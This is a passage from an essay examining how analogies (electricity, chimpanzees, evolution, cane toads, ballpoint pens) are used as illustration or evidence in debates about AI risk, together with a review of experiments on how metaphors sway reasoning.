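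"AI as Normal Technology" uses one other historical comparison differently, to illustrate a limit on forecasting rather than as evidence of how fast AI will spread. It argues that people at the dawn of the Industrial Revolution could usefully have thought about an industrial world, but that trying to predict electricity or computers would have been futile. The comparison explains why the essay doesn't describe what comes after the world it envisions.

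### A modest word that people hear as reassurance

Several readers accepted much of the argument but disliked its title. Ethan Zuckerman, writing in Prospect in June 2025, was sympathetic but worried about the word "normal". In *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a reader took Narayanan to expect AI to progress gradually, over a few decades, to systems that can replace people in much of what they do, and thought that, if so, "normal" was "just the wrong word for this". Watters (2026) also criticised the word's rhetorical effect in *Refusing "Normal Technology"*, a talk about AI in education.

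A harsher critic writes in *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) that Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is popular mainly because people want it to be true. The critic also accuses them of denying that they understate AI's impact and then understating it. This is close to accusing them of a motte and bailey, in which they use a harmless definition of "normal" to defend a comforting forecast.

Narayanan and Kapoor had already tried to clear up the misunderstanding in their guide. They wrote that normal doesn't mean mundane or predictable, and that in an ideal world a better title would have been "AI as Technology". They described their thesis, that we should treat AI like other powerful general-purpose technologies, as "a very weak claim" that many readers find almost tautological.

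Some of the thesis is hard to deny. "AI as Normal Technology" says that a long chain of causes connects AI's capabilities to its effects on society, and that benefits and risks arise when people deploy AI rather than when they develop it. It draws the much bolder conclusion that we needn't worry as much about how fast capabilities improve, even if AI begins to improve itself. But a company could deploy a dangerous system internally, where it might do harm long before law firms or hospitals had adopted it. Calling the whole thesis "very weak" makes it sound safer from objections than it is.

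This is a fair complaint about how they describe their thesis, but it doesn't show that the analogy shifts from evidence to illustration. In 2025 they use electricity as evidence about the speed of change, and they don't later call it a mere illustration. They also state their boldest views in the same guide, including that superintelligence is either incoherent or impossible, depending on the definition.

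Other people sometimes make the reassuring version stronger. The episode description for The Ezra Klein Show's *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026) says that Narayanan and Kapoor see AI as so similar to earlier technological revolutions that people already have "a road map" for handling it, though in the guide they had called AI's social effects three to five years ahead "anyone's guess". Vinsel (2026), in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption*, also went further than they do, saying that people are adopting generative AI so normally that it's "boring even", but that claim was about adoption, not everything AI might do.

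### Machines that do the thinking

The most common objection to the comparison is that earlier technologies did not automate thinking. The Effective Altruism Forum reader observes that when machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, and that it isn't clear what work they would move to if machines took over thinking too. In *AI is not a normal technology*, theahura (2026) argues that the whole debate depends on whether AI will be able to do everything a human can do, but better. He sees no reason why it couldn't, since companies can pay people to record themselves doing any task and train the next model on the recordings.

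This is a real difference, but its effect on the diffusion argument depends on what held earlier technologies back. The Forum reader's version doesn't affect the argument, because it accepts that the change may take decades and objects to calling it normal. theahura mostly describes where things will end up. Even if he is right that no jobs will be left, we still wouldn't know whether the last one will go in 2030 or 2080.

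The objection is stronger when applied to the factories themselves. Part of the delay came from owners having to work out how to organise an electric factory, which electricity could not help them do. An AI system that could redesign a company would shorten that part. It would do less about delays caused by old buildings, distrustful customers or slow legislatures. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of air traffic control, which still depends on mid-twentieth-century technology although the drawbacks are plain. More intelligence would not necessarily fix that.

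theahura adds that AI systems could manage other AI systems. If so, a new company might consist almost entirely of AI from the start and have no old habits to change. It would still need customers, suppliers and permission to operate, but it could avoid much of the reorganisation that delayed the factories. This is the critics' best answer to the diffusion argument, and testing it would require evidence about how well such companies perform.

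Automating thought could also make the gains smaller. Frey (2026), in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution*, agrees that AI automates something fundamentally different from what the personal computer and the internet did, but concludes that it creates a bottleneck those tools largely avoided and that productivity will probably disappoint. The difference alone therefore doesn't show whether the gains will be larger or smaller.

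Average adoption may be the wrong measure for the most serious risks. The effect of AI on national productivity depends on millions of firms, but a single group could misuse a powerful model while most firms were still learning to use it. Slow diffusion gives society time it can use to prepare for such misuse, but it doesn't slow down the first user.

### Where Narayanan and Kapoor stand in 2026

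Recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that automates AI research, is important here because AI companies can themselves adopt AI very early. In the 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor said that it wouldn't lead to superintelligence, because better technical design can't overcome the outside obstacles to building and deploying powerful systems. They admitted in a footnote that their whole thesis was more likely to be wrong if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

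By July 2026 the exception was no longer confined to footnotes. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a keynote at a leading machine learning conference, Narayanan (2026) called the framework correct "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as one caused by recursive self-improvement. He still thought no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. He openly acknowledged that the exception narrows the earlier claim, which was supposed to hold even if AI improved itself.

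Kapoor and Narayanan announced a new research organisation with Rishi Bommasani on 10 November 2026. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI "a transformative general-purpose technology" and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. They still think that human and organisational change will limit the pace of social transformation more than technical progress will. The four theses that define their position do not include the word "normal", although their newsletter still has it in its title.

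Their research agenda begins with how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. They report a test in which expert reviewers unambiguously rejected research papers written by leading AI agents, and they plan to repeat it with better models. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed. If clinical trials delay new drugs, for example, they want to ask how to make trials faster. Whether change is as slow as they predict therefore depends partly on whether people choose to remove such bottlenecks.

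### LeCun's ballpoint pen

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a much slighter comparison in 2023, when politicians were discussing whether to license AI developers. In a joke he posted on Twitter, an engineer invents the ballpoint pen. People online demand a ban because somebody could write misinformation or hate speech with it, and a pencil magnate asks the government to license pen manufacturers.

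The pen joke appeals to a principle, as Waller's deductive analogies do, and doesn't describe a mechanism or make a prediction. It implies that if you wouldn't ban pens because of what people might write, you shouldn't ban AI for that reason either. This is a reasonable challenge to someone whose only worry is hateful text, although a pen can't produce a million messages overnight. The joke also mocks companies that ask for regulation to keep out competitors, but we would have to examine AI companies' lobbying to know whether they were doing that.

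LeCun's joke includes "doomers" among the people who panic about pens, so readers may think it applies to the fear that AI will pursue its own goals. The joke is no argument against that fear, because a pen, like Google Maps in Wiblin's interview with Cotra, does only what somebody designed it to do, and the dispute is about whether advanced AI will be like that. The reply that pens can't plan is a good one on this point, but it doesn't refute the argument about hate speech.

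LeCun has since turned to an analogy with the printing press, which has more history to draw on. Belshaw (2026), in *On the importance of Open Source AI*, reproduces a keynote LeCun gave at a United Nations event, and praises its use of this analogy and its phrase "medieval obscurantism". Historians can at least compare places that restricted printing with places that did not, and find out what harm the restrictions did.

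## When the accusation of shifting is fair

To show a role shift, a critic needs two passages by the same person, one from before a challenge and one from after it. The table compares the six cases.

| Analogy | Strongest use found | Use under challenge | Same person? | What the critic refuted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chimpanzee (Cotra) | A better guide to AI than Google Maps | None, since nobody in the interview challenged it | Nothing to compare | Barnett: the chimpanzee as a mental model of AI |
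| Human evolution (Yudkowsky and Soares) | The closest precedent for how training shapes desires | Defenders call it an illustration or one premise among several, and some also defend it as evidence | No | MacAskill: evolution as a guide to how hard alignment is |
| Paperclips (Bostrom) and dragons (Yudkowsky and Soares) | Paperclips: a goal that an AI could have. Dragons: an if-then claim about slow progress | A defender restates the wider argument without stories | No | Pinker: a machine that misunderstands its orders. Barnett and colleagues: dragons as evidence |
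| Shapes that pass one test (Sabien) | Most systems that pass have the wrong goals | The same claim, with slightly less confidence | Yes | Davis: the step from many shapes to likely failure |
| Stochastic parrot (Bender) | Correct answers come "just by chance" | Bender: a description of a machine without understanding. Mitchell: a name for an error people make | Bender made both the claim about chance and the description, and withdrew neither | Barak: the step from a model's training to its abilities |
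| Electricity (Narayanan and Kapoor) | Evidence that AI's economic effects will take decades | Still evidence, though they call their wider thesis "very weak" | Yes | Several critics: the word "normal", and the likeness between AI and machines that don't think |

None of the six shows the complete pattern. Sabien, Bender, and Narayanan and Kapoor answered objections themselves, and all of them kept the strong use of their analogies. The evolution and parrot analogies look most like shifts because it is easy to place a bold sentence next to a modest one, but the most sharply contrasting sentences come from different people.

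MacAskill, Davis and Barak criticized uses of analogy that a reader can find in the texts or reasonably take from them, but Pinker's objection about an idiotic machine and the complaint that dragons don't exist were misdirected. A critic can also identify an analogy's role correctly and then judge it by the standards of a different role. RealClearBooks' *Against Safetyism* (2023) describes the paperclip maximizer as a thought experiment designed to illustrate the risks of superintelligence, then objects that such stories assume a superintelligent AI "will invariably turn evil". Bostrom claimed only that such a machine could exist, so his story doesn't depend on every superintelligent AI turning out that way, or on the machine being evil.

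### A test in five steps

1. Find the passage in which the analogy persuades, and read the sentences around it.
2. Remove the analogy and see whether the conclusion still has support.
3. Find the defence, meaning what the speaker said about the analogy when somebody challenged it.
4. Check that the speaker and the claim are the same in both passages.
5. Check whether the strong use returned once the challenge was over.

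The accusation is clearly fair for the speaker at the public meeting, who argued "so we know what will happen" from the cane toads alone, then called them an illustration, and half an hour later used them as evidence again.

In real cases, even the first step, establishing what the author originally claimed, can be hard. *Varieties of Doom*, a LessWrong post, disagrees with Bostrom and predicts that AI systems will probably understand what we mean by the goals we give them before they are superintelligent. But the passage it quotes from him begins, "The AI may indeed understand that this is not what we meant." A commenter pointed out that this is the opposite of what the post's argument required. The discussion then turned to what Bostrom "leads the reader to understand", rather than what he literally says in any one passage. An overall impression of an author can be accurate, but it's hard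 to compare with a later defence because nobody can say exactly which claim the author is supposed to have retreated from.

Removing the analogy can also mislead. If the conclusion is still supported, the analogy was probably not essential to the argument, though it may still have been what convinced people. If no support is left, either the analogy was the evidence or the speaker never had any. Someone who says that AI will ruin us and adds a remark about toads has made a bare assertion, and may not think the toads prove it. A word such as "so" or "therefore" linking the analogy to the conclusion helps show that the speaker meant it as evidence.

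An update to Shackel's 2014 post for the Uehiro Centre contains a useful check for the third step. Some readers had defended Foucault by pointing out that he had redefined "truth". Shackel answered that if Foucault had never been talking about truth, it would make no sense for him to use the word. A critic can likewise ask whether the modest reading of an analogy makes sense of what the speaker originally said. If the toads were only an illustration, the speaker had no grounds for saying "so we know".

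The last step, when the speaker goes back to using the analogy as a reason, is the most informative. Honest speakers and shifters would both say "I was only illustrating." Suppose, with invented numbers, that 90% of each would say it. The likelihood ratio is then 1, so hearing this defence shouldn't change a listener's suspicion. Now suppose that 80% of shifters later use the analogy as a reason again, while only 10% of honest speakers do so, through carelessness. The likelihood ratio for that return is 8. A listener who began with a 20% suspicion that the speaker was shifting, or odds of 1 to 4, should now have odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%.

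### Changes that look like shifts

A speaker makes an honest concession when they weaken a claim, say so and don't later return to the stronger version. Early in her interview with 80,000 Hours, Cotra largely agreed with Wiblin that training a neural network resembles a sped-up version of evolution, but she named an important disanalogy, that evolution selects genomes and not brains. She still thought that neural networks were a little more like evolution than like a person learning, but she wasn't sure, and their recent success pushed her towards the comparison with learning. Listeners could tell what she had conceded and why, so they could hold her to it later.

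Speakers often don't say whether an analogy is meant as illustration or evidence until somebody objects, so their first explanation can easily look like a retreat. If the original context allows either reading, the speaker was unclear, which is a smaller fault than evasion. Frightening language doesn't settle whether the accusation is fair, because people who use an analogy to make a valid point usually also choose words that create a mood in its favour.

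Readers misjudge what a piece of writing is for even when they are watching for this mistake. One LessWrong commenter "saw red" at an analogy Barnett used in the discussion of his post, then remembered Barnett's point that people can easily produce analogies for almost any conclusion. Shackel himself ended his 2014 post worried about an internet forum where somebody had understood the motte-and-bailey idea but drawn the wrong lesson from it. Readers told him the forum was satire, and he admitted it had fooled him.

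A popular version beside a technical one is also acceptable if both have the same conclusion. The popular version can leave out premises, and the technical one can add qualifications about method. The difference is a problem when the popular conclusion is stronger. A reader of Shackel's post described cranks who tell the public conspiracy theories about vaccines but tell experts they merely have concerns. If the toad speaker had published a paper estimating a 10% chance of disaster, telling people at the meeting "we know what will happen" would be unfair to them, even if the speaker never contradicted the paper in front of an expert.

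The same comparison works for early and late versions of a view. Narayanan and Kapoor called their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute "merely the initial articulation of our views" and promised to elaborate. Later additions are retreats only if they quietly replace a claim the essay made.

### What the conversation is for

The first step of the test requires knowing what an analogy was meant to do, and its wording often doesn't show this. Walton and Hyra (2018), in *Analogical Arguments in Persuasive and Deliberative Contexts*, argue that nobody can evaluate an analogy from its premises and conclusion alone, because its purpose in the conversation affects how much it has to prove. They warn that students who have learned to spot arguments from analogy tend to see them everywhere, and that treating an explanation as an argument can be a serious error.

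Sometimes the setting makes an analogy's purpose obvious. In 2001 two baseball fans fought over the ball from Barry Bonds's record 73rd home run, and the case went to court. Law professors cited an old ruling that chasing a fox doesn't make it yours. Courts treat earlier cases as reasons, so anyone in the courtroom would take the fox case as an argument rather than an illustration.

Walton and Hyra distinguish two kinds of conversation. In a persuasion dialogue, people disagree about whether something is true, and one side has a burden of proof. In a deliberation dialogue, people have to choose what to do, and neither side starts with that burden. The same comparison can be used in both. In a *Newsweek* article, a Saudi activist compared seeking political change to crossing a minefield, which requires slow, concentrated steps. This can support the claim that activism in Saudi Arabia is dangerous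 or the advice that activists should go slowly. Few *Newsweek* readers needed the advice, so Walton and Hyra conclude that the comparison was meant to help persuade them of the danger.

The distinction matters for AI because speakers often move between the two kinds of question. Suppose the toad speaker had answered the engineer, "You may be right that it won't happen, but the town shouldn't take the risk." This could be a fair change of subject, from what will happen to what the town should do, even if it might look like a retreat from evidence to possibility. A small chance of a terrible result can be a good reason not to do something. But the speaker would have to admit that "we know what will happen" was too strong, and would still need some reason to think the chance large enough to matter.

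Even specialists find it hard to work out a speaker's purpose. The argumentation theorists Walton and Hyra also discuss a 2011 *Newsweek* column that compared Barack Obama with Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who tried to appease Hitler. On their reading, the column's stated conclusion was that Obama should resign. They first write that the analogy doesn't fit the criteria for a persuasion dialogue. On the next page they write that it fits a persuasion dialogue better, because the advice is really a partisan attack, and they speak of a "concealed dialectical shift". A critic who has only one quotation from a podcast should therefore treat any judgment about the speaker's purpose as a guess.

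### Different people, one doctrine

The fourth step requires a single speaker, but Shackel would drop that requirement when the charge is against a doctrine. A critic of the evolution analogy would then not need to find one person who both relied on it and disowned it.

The objection is that this blames people for what others said. Bensinger is responsible for his own reply to MacAskill, not for an essay that Soares wrote three years earlier. Shackel's answer covers only people who declare that they hold the same doctrine, and worry about AI is not a doctrine in his sense. Christiano, for example, takes the risk seriously but considers natural selection a weak analogy. Barnett's ten examples come from people as different as Norbert Wiener and the journalist Ezra Klein. Bender and Mitchell come closer to meeting Shackel's condition because they co-wrote a paper. But the claim that a model's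 correct answers are luck isn't in the paper, so Mitchell isn't committed to it.

People also differ in how well they can defend a position. If one supporter of the evolution analogy can answer MacAskill and another can't, the second will probably retreat to a safer claim, perhaps more because they argue less well than because the analogy is weak.

A critic could instead complain that a group's careful members don't correct its careless ones. This is fairer because it concerns the careful members' own conduct. But silence is weak evidence of agreement. As another commenter on Barnett's post observed, people have limited time and tend to spend it criticising bad arguments for conclusions they reject. The best way to find out what someone believes is to ask them which version they accept. If they accept only the modest one, the critic should discuss that one with them and raise the bold one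 with people who hold it.

Shackel also says that diagnosing a doctrine as a motte and bailey is "invariably fatal" to it. This seems right when the modest claim is trivial, as it is with Foucault's redefined "truth". But the modest claims about AI are not trivial. If training might give a powerful system goals that nobody intended, many people would want to act on that even if the chance were well below 50%. A critic who shows that a group moves between "will" and "might" discredits the group's certainty, but still has to answer the claim that it might happen.

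### Attacking the comparison and missing the point

A commenter on the LessWrong copy of Barnett's post, apparently Steven Byrnes, complained about people who object to what an analogy compares AI with and ignore the point of the comparison. He gave the example of somebody who had recently compared language models to mattresses. A critic could correctly reply that you can't sleep on a language model, but that would be irrelevant. His other examples were his physics textbook, which compared electromagnetic fields to shaking strings, and Shakespeare, who compared a woman to a summer's day. He refused to say whether AI is more like aliens or today's language models, because the answer depends on what somebody is arguing. He also objected that Barnett had presented his ten quotations without their context, so readers couldn't tell whether the speakers had used the analogies well.

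Barnett replied that the policing was selective. As he remembered it, LessWrong readers objected strongly when he compared AI to domesticated animals. He thought they would have objected far less if he had compared it to aliens, even though nobody has ever observed any. Byrnes answered that people should stop policing both comparisons. That rule is right for a single argument, but it doesn't fully answer Barnett. If a community looks for disanalogies only in comforting comparisons, mostly frightening ones will survive, even if every objection is sound, and the surviving analogies will be poor evidence of how dangerous AI is.

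Byrnes also seems to be the "Steve" who criticised David Manheim's *Biorisk is an Unhelpful Analogy for AI Risk*. In his imagined example, someone says that the world might neglect its defences even after an AI disaster, since it did so after COVID, and a listener dismisses this by citing Manheim's post. But the speaker claimed only that such neglect was "not inconceivable", and one real case is enough to support that. Steve then asked whether he and Manheim were more alike or more different. The question has no general answer, because they would be very similar in a conversation about blood circulation and probably quite different in one about films.

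Manheim said that in practice people were making the comparison badly. He argued that if people kept saying that anyone who dislikes Steve will probably dislike David, a general warning would be reasonable. His post also said that the disanalogies were a caution and "not a reason on its own to reject parallel approaches". Steve agreed that "often an unhelpful analogy" would be a better title. This small change makes the warning harder to use against someone whose comparison is sound.

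People can abuse the accusation of shifting in a similar way, by making it impossible to answer. A commenter told Shackel that opponents of postmodernism exploit ambiguous claims as often as postmodernists do. Shackel doubted this, and replied that people can retreat to the motte by complaining that a critic has attributed something absurd to them. Some people do retreat this way, but people who never made the absurd claim will complain too. An accuser should therefore be able to say what would clear the author, such as an earlier text that uses the analogy only as an illustration.

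Critics often don't need to accuse an essay of shifting between illustration and evidence. *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor from the forecasting group AI Futures Project, lists the claims it disputes, including that AI will diffuse slowly and that it can be controlled without alignment. Both claims are about AI, so readers can judge the objections without deciding whether the original essay used electricity as an illustration or as evidence.

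## Stating what an analogy is for, and whether readers heed it

If Cotra had said in one sentence what the chimpanzee analogy was for, Barnett would not have had to guess. Darwin wrote such a sentence in a letter to the botanist John Henslow, where he called natural selection probable "in some very slight degree" based on the analogy with domestic breeding and on what people already knew about variation and the struggle for existence. Henslow could tell that the analogy was weak evidence and that most of the support would have to come from elsewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some scholars reject this account of how Darwin reasoned, but the sentence is a good model either way.

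Other authors say what a comparison does not do. Barnett did this for his evocative picture of the future, and Sabien promised to do it whenever he used a helpful falsehood. Authors can only add such a disclaimer if they notice that a comparison could mislead. Sabien added none to his drawing of shapes because he believed what it implied.

Leong's suggestion of pairing an analogy with a plausible rival depends less on the author's self-knowledge, as long as opponents would accept the rival as their own. Searching the whole reference class is harder. Someone using the chimpanzee analogy would have to collect records of animals raised in homes, including those that never hurt anyone, and decide whether to count dogs. People on the other side will propose a different list, which is known as "reference class tennis". Someone discussing Barnett's post suggested that a reference class is good only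 to the extent that it is uncontroversial, and that people who argue over reference classes in this way are really trading analogies.

The same suggestion ranks analogies below both reference classes and scientific models. According to the philosopher Daniela Bailer-Jones, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites, we judge an analogy by how alike the source and target are, and a model by how well it accounts for the evidence about the target. Someone with a good model of how rewards shape an AI system's behaviour could test it on the next system and would not need the chimpanzee analogy.

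Some people who explain AI risk in public use many different comparisons for the same claim, so that nobody takes any one of them as proof. This can imply that the comparisons are illustrations without saying so. But if all of them are frightening, a listener may well count them as several pieces of evidence.

### One comparison written three ways

Suppose a town councillor writes, "Publishing a powerful AI model is like releasing cane toads." Publishing here means letting anyone download the model and run it. The councillor could have meant any of these:

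- As an illustration: "Once a company has published a model it can't get it back, because everyone who has a copy can make more. Picture the cane toads spreading across Queensland. They are only a picture, and my reason is that people can copy files."
- As a possibility: "Some people say that experts would never release something they couldn't take back. Experts released the cane toads in 1935 and couldn't take them back, so it does happen. I don't know how often."
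- As evidence: "I used to put the chance that publishing this model would do serious harm at 10%. The record of introduced species, including the harmless ones, moves me to 12%, because a published model also spreads by copying. If its makers could disable the copies, I would go back to 10%."

If the toads are an illustration, the councillor still has to show that people do copy published models and that nobody can recall the copies. The illustration would still work if the toads turned out to be a myth. But if somebody questions the claim about copying, the councillor can't answer by mentioning the toads again.

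In the possibility version, the story has to be true, and somebody has to hold the view it refutes. The councillor also can't conclude from the story that *this* release will probably go badly, and needs a separate reason to worry about it.

The evidential version commits the councillor to the most. The councillor must have looked at the record of introduced species and must defend the claim that toads and models spread for the same reason. Moving from 10% to 12% implies a likelihood ratio of only about 1.2, so readers can see that the claim is modest. They also know in advance what would make the councillor withdraw it.

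Each version takes three sentences where the original took one, so it is worth asking whether readers would take any notice.

### The beast and the virus

The best-known experiments on how metaphors affect reasoning are about crime. In *Metaphors We Think With*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2011) gave 485 students a short report about rising crime in the fictional city of Addison. Half read a version that described crime as a wild beast preying on the city, and half read one that described it as a virus infecting the city, with the same crime figures. Asked what Addison should do, 74% of those who read the beast version favoured enforcement, such as more police or jails, compared with 56% of those who read the virus version. The rest favoured social reform, such as better schools. Only 3% said the metaphor had influenced them most, while the vast majority said the crime figures had.

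Four online experiments followed. When the reports differed only in the word "beast" or "virus", there was still a gap of 71% to 54%. The gap disappeared when people thought of a synonym for one of the words before reading a report that contained neither, so the word had to describe crime to have an effect. In another experiment, 178 people chose which aspect of Addison to investigate further, and 40% of those who read "beast" chose the police or the prisons, compared with 22% of those who read "virus". But the metaphor had no significant effect when Thibodeau and Boroditsky moved it from the first sentence to the last. They concluded that a metaphor works by influencing how people interpret what they read after it.

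If that is right, an author who wants an analogy only to illustrate could put it after the argument without losing anything. But one experiment is weak support for this advice, and other researchers soon questioned the basic effect.

Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2013), in *Natural Language Metaphors Covertly Influence Reasoning*, found the effect again when people chose from a list of measures. Steen, Reijnierse and Burgers (2014), in *When Do Natural Language Metaphors Influence Reasoning?*, pointed out that this research had not tested a version without a metaphor or measured what people thought beforehand. They ran one experiment in the Netherlands and three in the United States, with 253, 259, 252 and 1,026 participants, and added a group that read "Crime is a problem". Participants ranked five measures and scored one point for each enforcement measure among their top two. In the largest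 experiment, the average score was 1.05 for people who read about crime as a beast, 1.09 for those who read about it as a virus and 1.10 for those who read about it as a problem. None of the four experiments found an effect of the metaphor.

Reading about crime changed people's opinions, whichever version they read. In the Dutch experiment, the average score rose from 1.16 before reading to 1.44 afterwards, and in the first American experiment it rose from 0.75 to 1.15. Someone who is more worried after reading an essay about AI may likewise be responding to the subject rather than to its chimpanzee analogy.

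In *Measuring Effects of Metaphor in a Dynamic Opinion Landscape*, Thibodeau and Boroditsky (2015) replied that the disagreement was due to one of the five measures, neighbourhood watch programmes and community outreach. On a scale from 0 for pure reform to 100 for pure enforcement, people had rated it 59 in the earlier research but 37 in 2014. Thibodeau and Boroditsky therefore counted it as reform, and combined part of the largest experiment by Steen and colleagues with a new one of their own. In the combined data, 34.0% of people who read the beast metaphor chose enforcement, compared with 29.6% of those who read the virus metaphor.

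Under the old classification, the same combined data showed the opposite effect. There was a good reason to reclassify the measure, but a result is fragile if its direction depends on how researchers count a single answer. A second new experiment avoided this problem by offering 521 people only two choices, street patrols or education. Patrols were chosen by 61.0% of the beast readers and 53.4% of the virus readers. This effect is 0.09 on Cohen's *w*, a common scale where 0.1 counts as small and 0.3 as medium.

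In the original 2011 experiments, the metaphor moved opinion by 18 to 22 percentage points, more than the 8 or 9 points separating Republicans from everyone else. In the two-choice experiment, it moved opinion by less than 8 points, while Republicans and Democrats differed by 22. The metaphor probably has some effect, but it is much smaller than the original experiments suggested.

### Does noticing a metaphor help?

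Labeling an analogy as an illustration only works if readers who notice the comparison can set it aside. The crime experiments give little reason to think they can. In the later ones, about 65% of participants could recall whether they had read about a beast or a virus, but Thibodeau and Boroditsky found that remembering the metaphor made no difference to how far it swayed them. This may not hold when an author tells readers to give a comparison no weight, which is different from readers simply recalling a word.

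A small German experiment comes closest to testing whether readers heed a label on an analogy. Christmann and Göhring (2016), in *A German-language replication study analysing the role of figurative speech in reasoning*, had 115 students and graduates read that crime either *is* or *is like* a beast or a virus. The word "like" openly marks a comparison. Those who read about a beast proposed more enforcement than those who read about a virus, but only when the text said "is".

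These results don't establish that marking a comparison takes away its force. Only 28 or 29 people read each version, and the analysis left out about a quarter of them because their answers mixed reform and enforcement equally. With those answers included, even the overall difference between beast and virus was no longer statistically significant. An effect that appears in one group of this size and not in another may easily be chance. Also, "like" only marks a comparison, whereas an author who writes "this is no evidence" tells readers how to treat it.

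### Ninety-one studies of political metaphors

*Metaphorical framing in political discourse through words vs. concepts* (Brugman, Burgers and Vis, 2019) combined 91 studies with 34,783 participants. Each study compared a metaphorical message about politics with a non-metaphorical one. The analysis left out the 2011 crime experiments, which had no such comparison, but included all four experiments by Steen and colleagues. The average effect was a Cohen's *d* of 0.11, meaning that the two groups' averages differed by 11% of a standard deviation. If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had read the metaphor would lean further in its direction about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

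Metaphorical words had almost no effect (0.04), while metaphorical concepts had a larger one (0.22). For example, a news report that concentrates on who is ahead in an election uses the metaphorical concept of a race, even if it never says "neck and neck". But such a report also gives readers different facts from a report about the candidates' policies, so some of the larger effect may come from the facts.

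The average effect was 0.29 on beliefs and 0.10 on attitudes such as support for a policy. This matters for AI because people mostly use analogies about it to change beliefs about what will happen. But metaphorical concepts had only about half as much effect on topics in science and education as on other topics. Brugman and colleagues also found signs that journals favour studies with larger effects, so the true averages may be slightly lower.

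Steen and colleagues mention the hypothesis that a metaphor changes opinions only when people need it to understand the subject. If so, analogies might affect opinions about AI more than opinions about crime, because everybody has some idea of what crime is but few people have any idea how developers train a neural network.

### Wording about AI

Many people already have their own metaphor for AI. Myra Cheng and her co-authors asked members of the public for theirs in *From tools to thieves* (2025), on the theory that a metaphor can reveal attitudes that people find hard to state directly. Because it was a survey, it doesn't show how hearing a metaphor affects people. But it suggests that even when an author avoids analogies, many readers will bring their own.

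Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested a related kind of language. They gave American participants seven or eight pages of articles about either chatbots or recommendation systems, the programs that suggest what to watch or buy. One version of the articles said that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Another group read unaltered articles warning about severe dangers from AI. Before and after reading, everyone answered questions on topics such as who is to blame when AI does harm and whether people could lose control of it. The analysis covered 815 people.

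The humanlike wording made little or no difference. When Hou and colleagues combined the two technologies, the evidence favoured no meaningful effect on 12 of 13 measures and was inconclusive on the other. After reading the warnings, though, people saw AI's effect on society as more negative. The data were about 147,000 times as probable if opinions had shifted as if they hadn't (a ratio called a Bayes factor). People also became less confident in safety testing, but the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after, which may explain part of that change. The warnings had no clear effect on whether people thought humans could lose control of AI.

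So an article's content seems to matter more than its wording, at least within one sitting. That is mildly reassuring, but calling a model's processing "thinking" is much less vivid than a story about a chimpanzee that kills its keeper. One of the warnings also suggested that AI might soon rival nuclear weapons in power, and the experiment can't show how much that comparison contributed to the warning's effect.

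Wording may matter more when people have to assign blame. *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators* (2025) reports that people who read a story about "Dr. AI" giving dangerous health advice assigned responsibility differently depending on whether the story described it as an agent or as an instrument that somebody used. The paper also discusses whether experience with AI protects people against such wording. Factory workers in an earlier study saw a robot as more human when the description said that "Paul" waited patiently through the lunch break than when it said that somebody had switched "UR-5" to idle, but another study did not find this with technology students. If experience does protect people, analogies most easily mislead newcomers, who are the main audience for them.

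### An experiment on labels

None of these experiments tests what happens when an author writes "this is only an illustration". A good test would begin with a short literal explanation of one worry about AI, for instance that good behaviour under supervision may not reflect good motives. Researchers would assign people at random to one of five versions:

1. the literal explanation, with an extra literal paragraph to make it as long as the others;
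2. the explanation with a chimpanzee raised in a family home;
3. the same, with a sentence before the chimpanzee saying that it is only an illustration and no reason to believe the claim;
4. the explanation with a golden retriever instead;
5. the retriever with the same label.

Before reading, after reading, and again a week later, everyone would estimate the probability that an AI system trained in this way would turn on its users. They would also answer questions that test whether they had understood the worry.

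The questions about understanding are essential because a good illustration can properly change someone's mind, as the pond of lilies changed the security officer's. A rise in worry among the chimpanzee readers would therefore not prove that they had mistaken an illustration for evidence. But if they became more afraid than the retriever readers without understanding the worry any better, the choice of animal would explain the difference. A label that worked would shrink that difference in fear without making either group understand less.

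Such an experiment would need about 1,300 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.11 standard deviations between two versions, the average in the political studies. If the label removed half of the effect, detecting that smaller difference would take about 5,200 people per group. The German experiment was far too small to do this.

### What labels cost

Labeling an analogy as illustration or evidence takes up space, and a speaker on a podcast can't stop to label every comparison. If an author labels everything, readers may also start to skip the labels.

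A writer could also abuse the label by writing "this is only an illustration", describing the chimpanzee's attack in detail, and relying on readers to be frightened anyway. The analogy's role would still shift from illustration to evidence, but the writer could point to the label if challenged. The five-step test therefore applies to labeled analogies too.

But labels are useful even if most readers ignore them, because they record what the author said the analogy was for. If the speaker at the public meeting had begun by saying that the toads were only an illustration, the engineer could have objected as soon as the speaker gave them as a reason to oppose the data centre. A label makes it much easier to find the two passages needed to fairly accuse someone of shifting between illustration and evidence.

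A more basic objection is that newcomers to the subject can't follow it without analogies. This is an argument for using analogies, and hardly anyone disputes it. Barnett himself grants that they help to explain new concepts. The councillor's illustration still includes the toads, and a newcomer would find it no harder to follow than the original sentence, and probably easier, because it makes clear which feature of the toads matters.

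Others reply that if careful people unilaterally drop analogies, they will lose the argument, because the public has little attention to spare and will hear only bad comparisons, such as the quip that calculators are superhuman at arithmetic and haven't taken over the world. The political studies suggest that the loss would be small on average, though a small advantage can still matter when millions of people are listening, as Hou and colleagues note about wording in general. However, anyone who makes this reply is relying on analogies to persuade people more than the underlying argument can. If analogies have that power, choosing them for their effect could easily mislead a large audience. Otherwise, little is lost by giving some of them up. In either case, an author can keep the analogy and add the label.

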